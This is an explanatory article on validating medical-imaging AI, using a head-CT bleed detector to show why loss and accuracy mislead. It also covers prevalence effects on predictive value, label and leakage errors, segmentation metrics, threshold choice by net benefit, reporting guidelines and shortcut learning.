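# Validating deep-learning models for medical imaging: checks beyond accuracy and loss curves

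## Why low loss and high accuracy do not show that a model is safe

A deep-learning model for medical imaging takes in a scan, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a head CT, and produces a score, label or outline relevant to the diagnosis. Developers train it on scans that doctors have already diagnosed, rather than writing its rules by hand. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs come close to the doctors' diagnoses.

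Validating a model means gathering evidence that it does a stated job well enough on the patients who will have the scans. Loss and accuracy are usually the first figures available, because standard training software reports them almost automatically. People who build models need both, but neither shows that a model is safe to use on patients, mostly because of how the two figures are calculated.

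In an invented example, a hospital takes 10,000 head CTs, one per patient, and 200 of them show bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage), which is an emergency. The prevalence, meaning the share of patients who have the disease, is therefore 2%. A model flags the scans that look like bleeding so that a radiologist opens those first.

### What goes in and what comes out

A head CT is a stack of cross-sectional images, each a grid of pixels whose values record how strongly the tissue at each point absorbs X-rays. Fresh blood absorbs more than brain does, so it looks brighter. The model turns these grids into a score between 0 and 1, which its developers usually read as the probability of bleeding. Whether 80% of scans that score 0.8 actually show bleeding is a matter of calibration, which needs its own test. To get a yes or a no, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above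 which the model flags a scan. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product at Geneva University Hospitals. The product returned a yes or a no for each scan, with a coloured heatmap over the suspected bleed.

Imaging models do four main jobs. Detection software marks areas that look abnormal. Diagnosis software estimates what the abnormality is, for instance how likely a breast lesion is to be cancer. Triage software reorders the queue of scans. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, describes it as software that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive scans and gives no other information from its analysis. Segmentation software outlines an organ or a lesion so a doctor can measure it. *A survey of loss functions for semantic segmentation* (2020) treats segmentation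 as classification of every pixel, which is why developers can train a segmentation model with the same loss as a yes-or-no model.

The bleed detector in the example is used for triage, so a radiologist still reads all 10,000 scans. If the software misses a bleed, the scan stays in the normal queue, perhaps for hours. A false alert moves a healthy patient's scan ahead of someone else's. The same errors would do far more harm if no radiologist read the scans.

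### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their labelled scans into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They fit the model to the training set in repeated passes, called epochs, and save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. They then run the checkpoints on the validation set and keep the one that does best. They don't use the test set until they have made that choice. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as standard across supervised learning. Developers need the separate test set because, if they try forty checkpoints on the same scans and keep the best, they are selecting partly for chance success on those scans.

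A good result on a validation set does not validate a model for clinical use, because the validation set is a tool for developing the model. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* describes a model trained on most of a set of 55,179 head CTs from five centres. On the 5,211 scans kept as the validation set, the model was 99.41% accurate. It was then connected to the image archive of an independent centre for over six months, and its accuracy on 452 scans there was 96.02%. Errors rose from about 6 per 1,000 scans to about 40.

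A locked test set avoids the bias of picking whichever model happened to score best, but it usually comes from the same hospitals as the training data. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that such data provide little evidence of how a model will perform at other hospitals or in other populations, and that the results are best read as upper bounds.

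### The loss, and what its curve can show

Training needs a single number to push down. That number is the loss, which measures how far predictions are from the labels, averaged over cases. For yes-or-no tasks the standard choice is binary cross-entropy, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) defines in a form equivalent to this:

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

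Here n is the number of scans, yᵢ is 1 if scan i shows bleeding and 0 if it does not, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of bleeding. One of the two terms is always zero, so the penalty is −ln p for a scan with a bleed and −ln(1 − p) for a healthy scan. For a scan with a bleed, the penalty is 0.11 at a prediction of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. A confident error is therefore penalized much more than a hesitant one. Developers train on this loss instead of on accuracy because, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, it falls smoothly as the predictions improve. Accuracy changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so it has no slope for the training procedure to follow.

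A loss curve plots the loss against training time. Developers usually draw one for the training set and one for the validation set. If both curves fall and then flatten, training has converged, and more of it would change little. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is probably overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the training scans that do not recur in new ones. *Overfitting*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, explains how to read the curves this way.

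The loss curve is only a rough guide. *Learning from few examples* (2022) studied models that classify a person's sex from photographs of the retina. Validation loss rose for most of the training run, while validation accuracy and AUC (a ranking measure explained below) followed training accuracy and AUC. The researchers conjectured that a few confident wrong answers drove the rise, because cross-entropy has no upper limit on the penalty for such answers.

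In *Beyond validation loss*, Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 40 epochs to tell twin from single pregnancies on ultrasound. The validation loss was best at epoch 22, but the share of twin pregnancies that the model caught, with false alarms held to 10% of single pregnancies, kept improving until epoch 29, and a related measure improved until epoch 39. A developer who stopped at the best loss would have released a model that was worse for clinical use. However, they compared the epochs on the validation data itself, so the gain for new patients is uncertain. Choosing by the clinical metric is not a universal remedy either. Apicella and colleagues compared selection criteria and found none that was best throughout, though they used tabular data and everyday photographs and did not test medical imaging.

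### What the loss hides

Suppose the head-CT model confidently misses 20 of the 200 bleeds, giving each a probability of 0.01. Each miss adds 4.605 to the summed loss, for a total of 92.1, or about 0.009 when averaged over 10,000 scans. A model that answers 0.5 for every scan has a loss of 0.69, so on a curve that starts near there, the effect of missing bleeding in 20 people would be barely visible.

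A small change in the predictions for healthy scans can also offset that 0.009. If the predicted probability on the 9,800 healthy scans drops from 0.02 to 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.010, making the total lower than it would have been without the confident misses. No healthy patient's care has changed. Low loss is generally easy to achieve when a disease is rare. A model that gives every scan the same probability of 0.02 has a loss of only 0.098, even though it cannot tell one patient from another.

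(The size of the data set matters here. Five such misses in a validation set of 200 scans would add 0.115 to the loss, enough to bend the curve. In a large set they vanish.)

Average accuracy and loss curves also don't show which patients a model misses. In the Geneva test, the software missed 53 of 331 scans with bleeding. Pedrini and colleagues reviewed them and found that 27 were subdural haemorrhages, which lie under the brain's tough outer membrane. Many of these were films of blood only 2 to 5 millimetres thick. The software caught 97.7% of scans that showed several types of bleeding at once, but 58.5% of those that showed a subdural haemorrhage alone.

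Sometimes the training loss does not measure performance per patient. Many head-CT models take in single slices, so their training loss averages over slices, and a separate rule must combine the slice scores into one answer per patient. Delahunt and colleagues found a similar arrangement in software that scores several short videos of a patient's blood sample to determine whether the blood has clotted. Across the settings they tried, performance per video was uncorrelated with performance per patient, so tuning for per-video performance did not improve results per patient.

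### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. If 200 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, a model that never flags anything is 98% accurate, even though it misses all 200.

Sensitivity and specificity measure a model's performance on diseased and healthy patients separately. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. The model that never flags has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. A more useful model, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would flag 180 of the 200 bleeds. It would correctly leave 9,310 healthy scans unflagged and raise false alerts on the other 490. Its accuracy would be (180 + 9,310) / 10,000, or 94.9%, which is lower than the 98% accuracy of the model that never flags. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* (Kocak, Klontzas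 and colleagues, 2025) advises against relying on accuracy alone in unbalanced data for this reason.

Models in real deployments can also have high accuracy while missing many cases. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, evaluated a bleed detector in a large practice whose radiologists read scans remotely. Prevalence was 2.70%, sensitivity 75.6%, specificity 92.1% and accuracy 91.7%. A model that never flagged a bleed would have been 97.3% accurate. The software missed 384 bleeds that radiologists reported, which the accuracy figure alone does not show.

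### Positive predictive value and the effect of prevalence

A radiologist who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The useful model flags 670 scans, of which 180 show bleeding and 490 do not. Its positive predictive value is therefore 180/670, or 27%, which means nearly three in four alerts are false.

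Nothing is wrong with the 95% specificity. There are 49 healthy scans for every bleed, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a small one. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The developers could then test the same model on a set of 10,000 scans enriched with positive cases, so that 2,000 show bleeding.

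| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with bleeding | 200 | 2,000 |
| True alerts | 180 | 1,800 |
| Missed bleeds | 20 | 200 |
| False alerts | 490 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 82% |

The model is the same and its accuracy has changed little, but an alert that was probably false is now probably true. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not reflect this difference because it is 92.5% in both columns. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives a similar example in which accuracy and balanced accuracy both stay high despite many false positives.

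Developers have good reasons to enrich test sets, since 10,000 ordinary scans contain only 200 bleeds and an expert must label every scan. In many test sets, more than 20% of scans show bleeding. The open data in *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm* included a test set of 491 head CTs, 41.8% of them with bleeding. At that prevalence, the model in the example would have a positive predictive value of 93%.

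Two of the real studies can be fairly compared. The positive predictive value was 73.2% in Geneva, where 15.4% of the scans showed bleeding, and 21.1% in the teleradiology practice, where 2.70% did. The Geneva software had somewhat better sensitivity (84%) and specificity (94.4%), but at a prevalence of 2.70% those figures would give a positive predictive value of only 29%. Most of the difference between the two sites therefore came from how common bleeding was among their patients.

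Low prevalence is not always the main reason for a low positive predictive value. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial product on 844 consecutive emergency scans at a Danish hospital, 7.5% of which showed bleeding. It produced 55 true alerts and 203 false ones, so its positive predictive value was 21.3%. They point out that many earlier studies inflated this value by using collections enriched with positive scans. In one study of the same software version, 52% of the scans were positive. At that prevalence, the Danish error rates would have given a positive predictive value of about 78%. But specificity was also lower in Denmark, at 74% compared with 95.3% in the earlier study. Recalculating the predictive value for a different prevalence assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay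 fixed, and in practice both can change when the patients or the scanners change.

False alerts also take up radiologists' time. In the teleradiology practice, radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on a healthy scan that the software had flagged and 8 minutes 38 seconds on one that it had not. Over 4,464 false alerts, the difference comes to about 77 hours. The scans themselves may account for some of it, since an image that the software misreads is probably harder for a person to read too.

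Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026) pooled 51 studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%, which they call equivalent to the performance of experienced clinicians. Even at those rates, about 71% of alerts would be false if prevalence were 2%. Among consecutive emergency patients in both Geneva and Denmark, radiologists in training had higher sensitivity and specificity than the software, although the Danish result comes from a single first-year resident.

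### AUC

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the model catch more bleeds but raise more false alerts. The ROC curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The area under the curve, the AUC, is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. In the example, it is the share of the 200 × 9,800 = 1.96 million such pairs in which the bleed has the higher score. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

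AUC does not depend on prevalence or the choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but a high AUC can hide failures on some patients. Suppose a model ranks 180 of 200 scans with bleeds above every healthy scan and scatters the other 20 at random among the healthy ones. Its AUC is 0.95, which most readers would call excellent, even though its scores for one in ten patients with bleeds are no better than random.

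A hospital also runs the software at one threshold, whereas the AUC averages performance over many thresholds that no hospital would choose. Cabitza and colleagues criticize the AUC for this and recommend that developers report performance within the range of thresholds clinicians would accept. Doing so can reverse the ranking of two models. Delahunt and colleagues illustrate this with two curves, the first with an AUC of 0.96 and the second with 0.90. If the clinic requires a specificity above 90%, only the part of each curve in that range matters, and there the second model scores 0.82 and the first 0.77.

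### Questions that remain open

A developer could report every figure above, honestly and to two decimal places, and a hospital would still need answers to these questions:

1. What does the maker claim the model does, for which patients, and does the test set fit that claim?
2. Does the model's score depend on the bleeding itself or on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease?
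3. Do the results survive distribution shift, such as another hospital, another scanner or the passing of a few years?
4. Can a doctor take the predicted probability at face value?
5. For which groups of patients is performance worse than the average?
6. Do radiologists who use the model find more bleeds, or find them sooner, and do their patients fare better?
7. What does a regulator check before sale, and what afterwards?
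8. Does the model work at this particular hospital, and would anyone there notice if it stopped working?
9. Is there evidence that such checks prevent harm, and how much can they establish at all?

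## Stating the clinical claim, building the test set and choosing the metrics

"The software detects bleeding on head CT" is a claim that almost no result could refute. If the software misses a third of the bleeds at one hospital, the maker can reply that the patients were unusual, that the scanner was old, or that nobody promised to find small bleeds. A claim becomes testable when it names the patients, the scanner, the person who uses the output, the decision that the output changes, and the lowest acceptable performance. For the bleed detector in the example, it could read:

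> In adults who have a head CT without contrast dye in the emergency department, on either of the hospital's two scanner models, the software flags at least 85% of patients with any fresh intracranial haemorrhage and leaves at least 90% of other patients unflagged. Radiologists use the alert to decide which scan to open next, and still read every scan.

Under "any fresh haemorrhage", even a film of blood 2 millimetres thick counts as a miss if the software fails to flag it. This matters because many of the misses in the Geneva test were thin subdural bleeds. The last sentence limits the claim to triage. If the hospital stopped reading unflagged scans, then at a sensitivity of 85% no radiologist would see the scans of 30 of the 200 patients with bleeding.

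Much of this is standard advice for authors. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a guideline for papers on prediction models, under which authors should state the target population, the model's purpose in the care pathway and its intended users. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for papers on diagnostic accuracy, adds the expertise users need and whether thresholds were fixed in advance or exploratory.

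The team should base the minimum sensitivity on the model's clinical use and record it before the test. Otherwise, a team that measures 83% could decide afterwards that 80% was good enough. The plan should also account for chance, for instance by requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 85%. A model that flags 180 of 200 bleeds has a sensitivity of 90% and a confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of 85.1% to 93.4%, so it narrowly meets the requirement. Flagging 45 of 50 bleeds gives the same sensitivity, but the interval starts at 78.6%, so the claim remains unproven. Fifty bleeds are too few here, and separate results for women or for one scanner would require even more bleeds in the test set.

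### Choosing the patients

The most trustworthy test set is consecutive: it includes every eligible scan from a given period. It reflects the hospital's own disease prevalence and includes its usual share of blurred scans and difficult cases, such as calcium deposits that look as bright as blood. The drawback is that experts have to label many scans.

Simple arithmetic can correct the positive predictive value for prevalence in an enriched test set, but bias in the choice of cases is harder to correct. Someone who searches an archive for haemorrhages will tend to find large ones with unambiguous reports, and may pair them with scans that show no abnormalities. Sensitivity and specificity will then both be too high, and adjusting for prevalence won't correct them. STARD-AI therefore has separate rows for the severity of disease in patients who have it and the other diagnoses in those who don't.

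A compromise is to take all the bleeds from a consecutive run of scans and a random sample of the rest. With 200 bleeds and 1,000 of the 9,800 other scans, experts label 1,200 scans instead of 10,000. If the software raises 50 false alerts in the sample, specificity is 95%, with an interval from 93.5% to 96.2%, and multiplying by 9.8 gives the 490 false alerts of the full run. However, somebody has to separate the bleeds from the other scans before drawing the sample. If they rely on the original reports, any bleed that the first radiologist missed will be counted among the 9,800, and the experts will not see about nine in ten of these missed bleeds.

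Excluding images from a test set can mislead as badly as enriching it. In *Ensuring Robust AI in Medical Imaging*, a lecture on brain MRI, Burgos describes images from the data warehouse of a network of 39 French hospitals. Reviewers graded 16% of a sample as good quality and rejected 26%. Testing a model only on the good images would reveal little about how it performs on most of what those hospitals produce. On research data, two types of model distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy participants with balanced accuracies of 85% and 87%. On the warehouse data, where the task was to identify patients with dementia, their balanced accuracies were between 69% and 74%. Poorer image quality probably explains only part of the drop, because the tasks differed and the warehouse labels came from diagnosis codes, whose unreliability Burgos lists as an unsolved problem.

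### The reference standard and its errors

Testing a model requires a reference standard for deciding whether each patient has the disease. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a guideline for papers on imaging AI, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) prefer this term to the popular "ground truth" because the label may itself be uncertain. A biopsy can often show whether a breast lesion is cancer, but for a head CT the standard is usually expert opinion, sometimes supported by a later scan.

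Tejani and colleagues ask authors to report who labelled the scans, how qualified they were, how much they disagreed, and what definitions they used, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The definitions affect the results, since "any fresh blood" and "blood that needs treatment" give different labels to a thin film of blood, and so different sensitivities for the same software. The labellers should not see the software's output, because a labeller who is unsure about a faint bright line may well call it blood after seeing a coloured heatmap over it.

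Because expert labels are expensive, many developers use a language program to extract labels from the original radiology reports. These programs can misread phrases like "haemorrhage cannot be excluded" or "the earlier subdural has resolved". Even a low error rate matters when the disease is rare. Suppose the program misses 5% of the 200 bleeds and wrongly marks 1% of the 9,800 healthy scans as bleeds. It then produces 288 positive labels, 190 correct and 98 wrong. The model in the example flags 90% of the real bleeds (171) and 5% of the mislabelled healthy scans (about 5). Its measured sensitivity is therefore 176/288, or 61%, although its true sensitivity is 90%.

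Label errors can also make a model look better than it is. If the radiologists' reports leave out 10 bleeds and the software misses the same 10, perhaps because they are faint, the test contains only 190 known bleeds. The software flags 180 of them, so the measured sensitivity rises from 90% to 94.7%. An error that raises the score is more dangerous than one that lowers it, because people are less likely to investigate a good result.

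A common remedy is to have experts re-read the scans on which the software and the label disagree. This helps, but it can only raise the software's score, because the experts will find that some of the software's apparent mistakes were correct and will never see the scans where the software and the label agree but are both wrong. For a fair check, experts must also re-read a random sample of the scans on which the two agree.

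### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases or their labels reaches the model or its developers in a way that would be impossible with new patients. The simplest example is a patient whose scans appear in both the training and test sets. People with a brain haemorrhage often have another scan within a day or two to see whether the bleed has grown. If a developer splits the data by scan, the first can go into the training set and the second into the test set, and the model can score well by recognising the patient's skull. Tejani and colleagues therefore say that the sets should generally be disjoint at the patient level or higher, for example by hospital.

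Developers can also leak information through their own choices. A team that picks its threshold on the test set, or tries five versions of the model on it and publishes the best, is using the test set as a second validation set.

Repeat scans of the same patient can make the average score misleading even when the data are split correctly. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* includes an example in which one patient supplies far more images than four others. The model does well on that patient and poorly on the rest, but the average over all images is high. Averaging within each patient first, and then across patients, reveals the poor performance.

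### Inputs that exist only in the benchmark

A test set can contain information that no clinic will have when it runs the model. *When Oracle Conditioning Misleads Deployment* (Cao, Pham and Pham, 2026) studied models that outline the heart on ultrasound. The models took in both the image and the phase of the heartbeat, a number for how far the heart has contracted. In the benchmark, that number came from the frames experts had marked as fully relaxed and fully contracted. In routine use nobody marks the frames beforehand, so software has to estimate the phase from the image.

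The researchers ran each model with the expert-derived phase, with an estimated phase and with a random one, and changed nothing else. They measured the Dice score, which compares the software's outline A with the expert's outline B:

Dice = 2 × (area in both A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On 50 held-out patients, one model scored 0.906 with the expert phase, the same as an ordinary model that used no phase. It scored 0.264 with the estimated phase and 0.038 with a random phase. A conventional benchmark would have included only the 0.906 result.

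Cao and colleagues built that model as a stress test, so 0.264 is not a typical figure. They trained it with a strong penalty that tied the outlines to the phase, and kept the checkpoint that performed best with the expert phase. Of three training runs, only one collapsed severely on the estimated phase, though all three did badly on random phases. The collapse came from how heavily the outlines depended on the phase being right, not from the estimator. On the validation data, a model trained without the penalty had an almost identical error in its estimated phase but lost only 0.004 of its Dice score, compared with 0.585 for the stress-test model.

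On a second data set of 1,276 videos, the same stressed design scored 0.922 with the expert phase, 0.917 with the estimated phase and 0.160 with a random phase. Testing with only the estimated phase would not have shown how much the design depends on a correct phase. That weakness might appear only when the estimates got worse, for example on a new machine.

The team then added noise to the phase during training and chose the checkpoint by its score with the estimated phase. On the 50 patients, the retrained model scored 0.909 and the ordinary model 0.906, so the extra input improved the score very little.

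A head-CT test set would have the same flaw if experts had already selected the relevant slices. For every input, a tester needs to know who or what will supply it in the emergency department overnight, and to test the model with input from that source.

### Measures for detection and segmentation

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest guide to choosing metrics. A consortium of 73 specialists agreed on its recommendations through repeated surveys. Users first state whether the software labels a whole image, finds objects, outlines a region, or finds and outlines separate objects. They then state whether the targets are small, whether their edges matter and how reliable the expert labels are. These answers determine which metrics are suitable. The choice should not depend on the training loss, so training with a Dice-based loss is not in itself a reason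 to report Dice. The recommendations rest on expert agreement because, as the consortium acknowledges, no method exists for proving one set of metrics better than another.

For software that labels whole scans, as the bleed detector does, the guide recommends the familiar measures, plus calibration where the predicted probability matters. Software that marks individual lesions needs different ones. The places in a scan where a lesion is absent cannot be counted, so there are no true negatives, and specificity, accuracy and AUC cannot be calculated per lesion. The tester first decides what counts as a hit, such as a mark whose centre falls inside the lesion, and how to treat two marks that hit the same lesion. A useful summary is then a plot of the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per scan.

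Results per lesion and per patient can differ widely. If the 200 patients with bleeding have 300 separate bleeds between them, and the software finds 210, including at least one in each of 180 patients, sensitivity is 90% per patient and 70% per lesion. The per-patient figure is the relevant one for triage, because a single mark is enough to move the scan up the queue. Per-lesion sensitivity matters more for counting tumours before and after chemotherapy.

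Dice is the usual measure for segmentation, but it can be high even when the software has missed a whole lesion. For example, a patient has a 30-millilitre haematoma and a separate 0.5-millilitre bleed elsewhere in the brain. The software outlines 30 millilitres, 28.5 of them correctly, and misses the small bleed. Its Dice score is 2 × 28.5 / (30 + 30.5), or 0.94. Outlining the small bleed perfectly as well would raise Dice only to 0.95, but would raise sensitivity per lesion from 50% to 100%. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives a more extreme example, in which software that finds one of three structures gets a higher Dice score than software that finds all three but outlines them less exactly.

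Calculating Dice over all the pixels in a data set makes this worse, because well-drawn large lesions in some patients can hide failures on small ones in others. At least one popular software library does this by default. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend computing the score for each image before averaging. They suggest treating the task as detection when the structures are small relative to the pixel size.

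Dice also takes no account of where along the edge the errors lie. Two outlines can have the same score when one is slightly loose all the way round and the other has a spike running into healthy tissue, which would matter a great deal to someone planning radiotherapy. The consortium therefore pairs an overlap measure with a boundary measure. Its default, when the expert outlines are themselves imprecise, is the normalised surface distance, the share of the two boundaries that lie within a set tolerance of each other, such as 2 millimetres. (Adding "intersection over union", another common overlap score, would tell a reader nothing new. It equals Dice / (2 − Dice).)

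Often the outline is only a step towards a number that the doctor uses. On the ultrasound images, that number was the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The repaired model of Cao and colleagues had a slightly better Dice score than the ordinary one but a slightly larger average error in ejection fraction (9.4 percentage points against 8.4). With 50 patients, the difference in error could be chance, but the better outlines did not demonstrably improve the measurement. This check also used expert-marked frames to decide when to measure, so errors in routine use could be larger.

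### Generated reports

Some newer products write a draft report instead of returning a score or an outline. *Metrics Reloaded* covers predictions that fall into fixed categories, so it doesn't apply to free text. Developers often evaluate drafts with measures from machine translation, which count the words or phrases that a draft shares with a radiologist's report. These measures can score a dangerously wrong draft higher than a correct one. Suppose the radiologist wrote "No acute intracranial haemorrhage. No midline shift." A draft that reads "Acute intracranial haemorrhage. No midline shift." contains only words from the original but reports a bleed that isn't there. A draft that reads "There is no bleeding inside the skull and the midline is central" is correct but shares only two words with the original.

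A better measure is the number of clinically significant errors. Radiologists compare each draft with the scan, list findings that are invented, missing, misplaced or wrongly graded, and mark which of these errors could change the patient's care. Reporting a right-sided bleed as left-sided is significant, while omitting a sinus cyst usually is not. Because this distinction requires judgement, at least two radiologists should mark the same reports. The set should include reports written by radiologists as a baseline, since those contain errors too, and the markers should not know which reports came from software.

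As with accuracy, a low prevalence can hide failures here, because a program that wrote "no haemorrhage" for every patient would rarely be wrong about bleeding. The error count therefore needs a separate figure for patients who have something wrong with them. Testers should also look for comparisons such as "unchanged since the previous scan" in drafts from software that never received a previous scan. It can pick up the phrase from the reports it learned on. (Regulators have their own questions about products that generate text.)

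### Setting the threshold from the harms

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alerts to accept for each additional bleed detected. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, reports that studies of diagnostic AI frequently omit details, including how the threshold was chosen.

One way to make the trade explicit is to ask at what probability of bleeding an alert is only just worth raising. Call that probability p. At p, the expected benefit of alerting equals the expected harm:

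p × (benefit of a true alert) = (1 − p) × (harm of a false alert)

The harm of a false alert, as a fraction of the benefit of a true one, is therefore p/(1 − p). At p = 5% this is 1/19, so someone who chooses 5% is treating one missed bleed as equal in harm to 19 false alerts. In the teleradiology practice, radiologists spent about a minute longer on a healthy scan when the software had flagged it. If that minute were the only harm, someone choosing 5% would be treating a timely alert for a bleed as worth about 20 minutes of a radiologist's time.

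Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put both kinds of result on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p), where TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts, n the number of patients and p the risk threshold for an alert. For the head-CT model at p = 5%, it is 180/10,000 − (490/10,000) × (1/19), or about 0.015, which is equivalent to catching 154 of the 200 bleeds with no false alerts. Flagging nobody gives a net benefit of 0. Flagging everybody gives 200/10,000 − (9,800/10,000) × (1/19), or about −0.032, so it does more harm than good.

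If the model's probabilities are accurate, the right threshold is p, so the software should flag every scan that scores above 0.05. Otherwise, developers can try several thresholds on the validation set and keep the one with the highest net benefit. Either way, the calculation must use the hospital's real prevalence. In the enriched set from the earlier example, where 20% of scans show bleeding, the same model has a net benefit of 0.178, and flagging everyone looks nearly as good, at 0.158.

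Flagging every scan is a poor comparison for triage. It would leave the queue in its old order, so nobody would gain or lose, whatever net benefit the formula gives. Net benefit assumes that each alert is worth the same however many others there are, which is reasonable when 7% of scans are flagged but less so as that share grows.

### Who decides what a miss is worth

The choice of p is a judgement about harms, so it can't be read from a data set. The people who make that judgement are exposed to different harms. Radiologists deal with the false alerts and patients suffer from the misses, while makers have an interest in figures that look good on both. In practice the maker often decides by default. The product in the Geneva test returned only a yes or a no, so its threshold was already set when it reached the hospital.

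Suppose an emergency doctor considers a missed bleed as bad as 99 false alerts, which means p = 1%, and the head of radiology considers it as bad as 19. The maker offers a second, lower threshold, which raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% and cuts specificity from 95% to 88%. At that threshold, the model would catch 10 more bleeds and raise 686 more false alerts.

| p | False alerts as bad as one miss | Current threshold | Lower threshold | Flag everybody |
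|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0175 | 0.0178 | 0.0101 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.0170 | 0.0166 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0154 | 0.0128 | −0.0316 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0126 | 0.0059 | −0.0889 |

The doctor should prefer the lower threshold and the radiologist the current one. The preference switches at about 69 false alerts per miss (686 / 10 = 68.6). By the doctor's values, the current threshold is worse by the equivalent of about 3 missed bleeds per 10,000 scans. By the radiologist's values, the lower threshold is worse by about 26. The difference between these figures is a fair argument for keeping the current threshold, though the doctor doesn't have to accept it.

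If they had disagreed only about whether a miss was worth 9 false alerts or 49, the current threshold would have had the higher net benefit either way, and they would not have needed to settle the disagreement. It therefore helps to calculate net benefit over the whole range of values that the parties hold, a method called decision curve analysis. If the better threshold changes within that range, somebody with authority over the service has to choose a value and record the reason, preferably after hearing from patients. They should do so before the test results arrive, because a maker who can pick p afterwards can usually find a value that favours the product.

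### What the reporting standards require

Readers can check all of this only if the paper reports it. The CLAIM guideline has 44 items, which authors mark yes, no or not applicable. The items include the intended use, how patients entered the study, the reference standard, the level at which the sets are disjoint, how the final model was chosen, and an analysis of its failures. The guideline discourages the word "validation", which medical readers and programmers understand differently, and recommends "external testing" for what most papers call external validation.

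The TRIPOD+AI checklist has 27 main items for any model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome. They cover how researchers chose the threshold, how they measured clinical usefulness (for example, by decision curve analysis), and where a reader can find the study protocol. Collins and colleagues avoid "validation" too, and write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". The newest of the three is STARD-AI, published in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). Its developers consulted more than 240 people, then added 18 new or modified items to an older standard for diagnostic tests. Its items include whether the mix of disease in the data matches that of the patients the test is meant for.

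A paper can satisfy every item on a reporting checklist and still be unreliable evidence. Its authors could state that they split the data by scan, took the labels from one radiologist's reports and chose the threshold on the test set. The reporting would be complete, but the sensitivity would still be too high. Collins and colleagues say their checklist is not for judging quality. Tejani and colleagues did not design theirs as a scoring system either, though some reviewers have used it as one. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* gives the same warning and refers readers to separate appraisal tools such as QUADAS-2.

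Reviewers use those tools to judge whether a study's design could have biased its result. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes how the newer QUADAS-3 is applied to each estimate separately, so one paper can need several judgements. If a paper claims that software beats radiologists, reviewers must also answer questions from an extension called QUADAS-C, such as whether both read the same scans and whether either reading could have influenced the other. A reviewer might find a low risk of bias in the estimate of a bleed detector's sensitivity but a high risk in the same paper's comparison with radiologists.

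## Testing whether the model reads the disease or a shortcut

A model can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the label, even one that is not a sign of the disease. Suppose the hospital in the example has one CT scanner beside the resuscitation room and another down the corridor. The first is used for the 3,000 sickest patients, of whom 150 have a bleed. The second is used for the other 7,000, of whom 50 have one. The scanners leave slightly different traces in the image, such as the grain of the noise or the shape of the headrest. A model that used only these traces, and no information about the brain, could give every scan from the first scanner a probability of 5% and every scan from the second 0.7%. Its loss would be 0.089, compared with 0.098 for a model that predicts 2% for every scan, and its AUC would be 0.73.

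The scanner is a shortcut here, and testing on held-out scans from the same hospital won't reveal it. Those scans come from the same two machines, and the sickest patients still go to the first, so the AUC is again 0.73. This isn't overfitting, because the link between scanner and illness is real at that hospital.

A real model would use both the choice of scanner and signs of blood in the image, which makes the shortcut harder to spot. The patients most at risk are those for whom the shortcut favors the wrong diagnosis, such as someone with a slow bleed who walks in with a headache and is sent to the second scanner.

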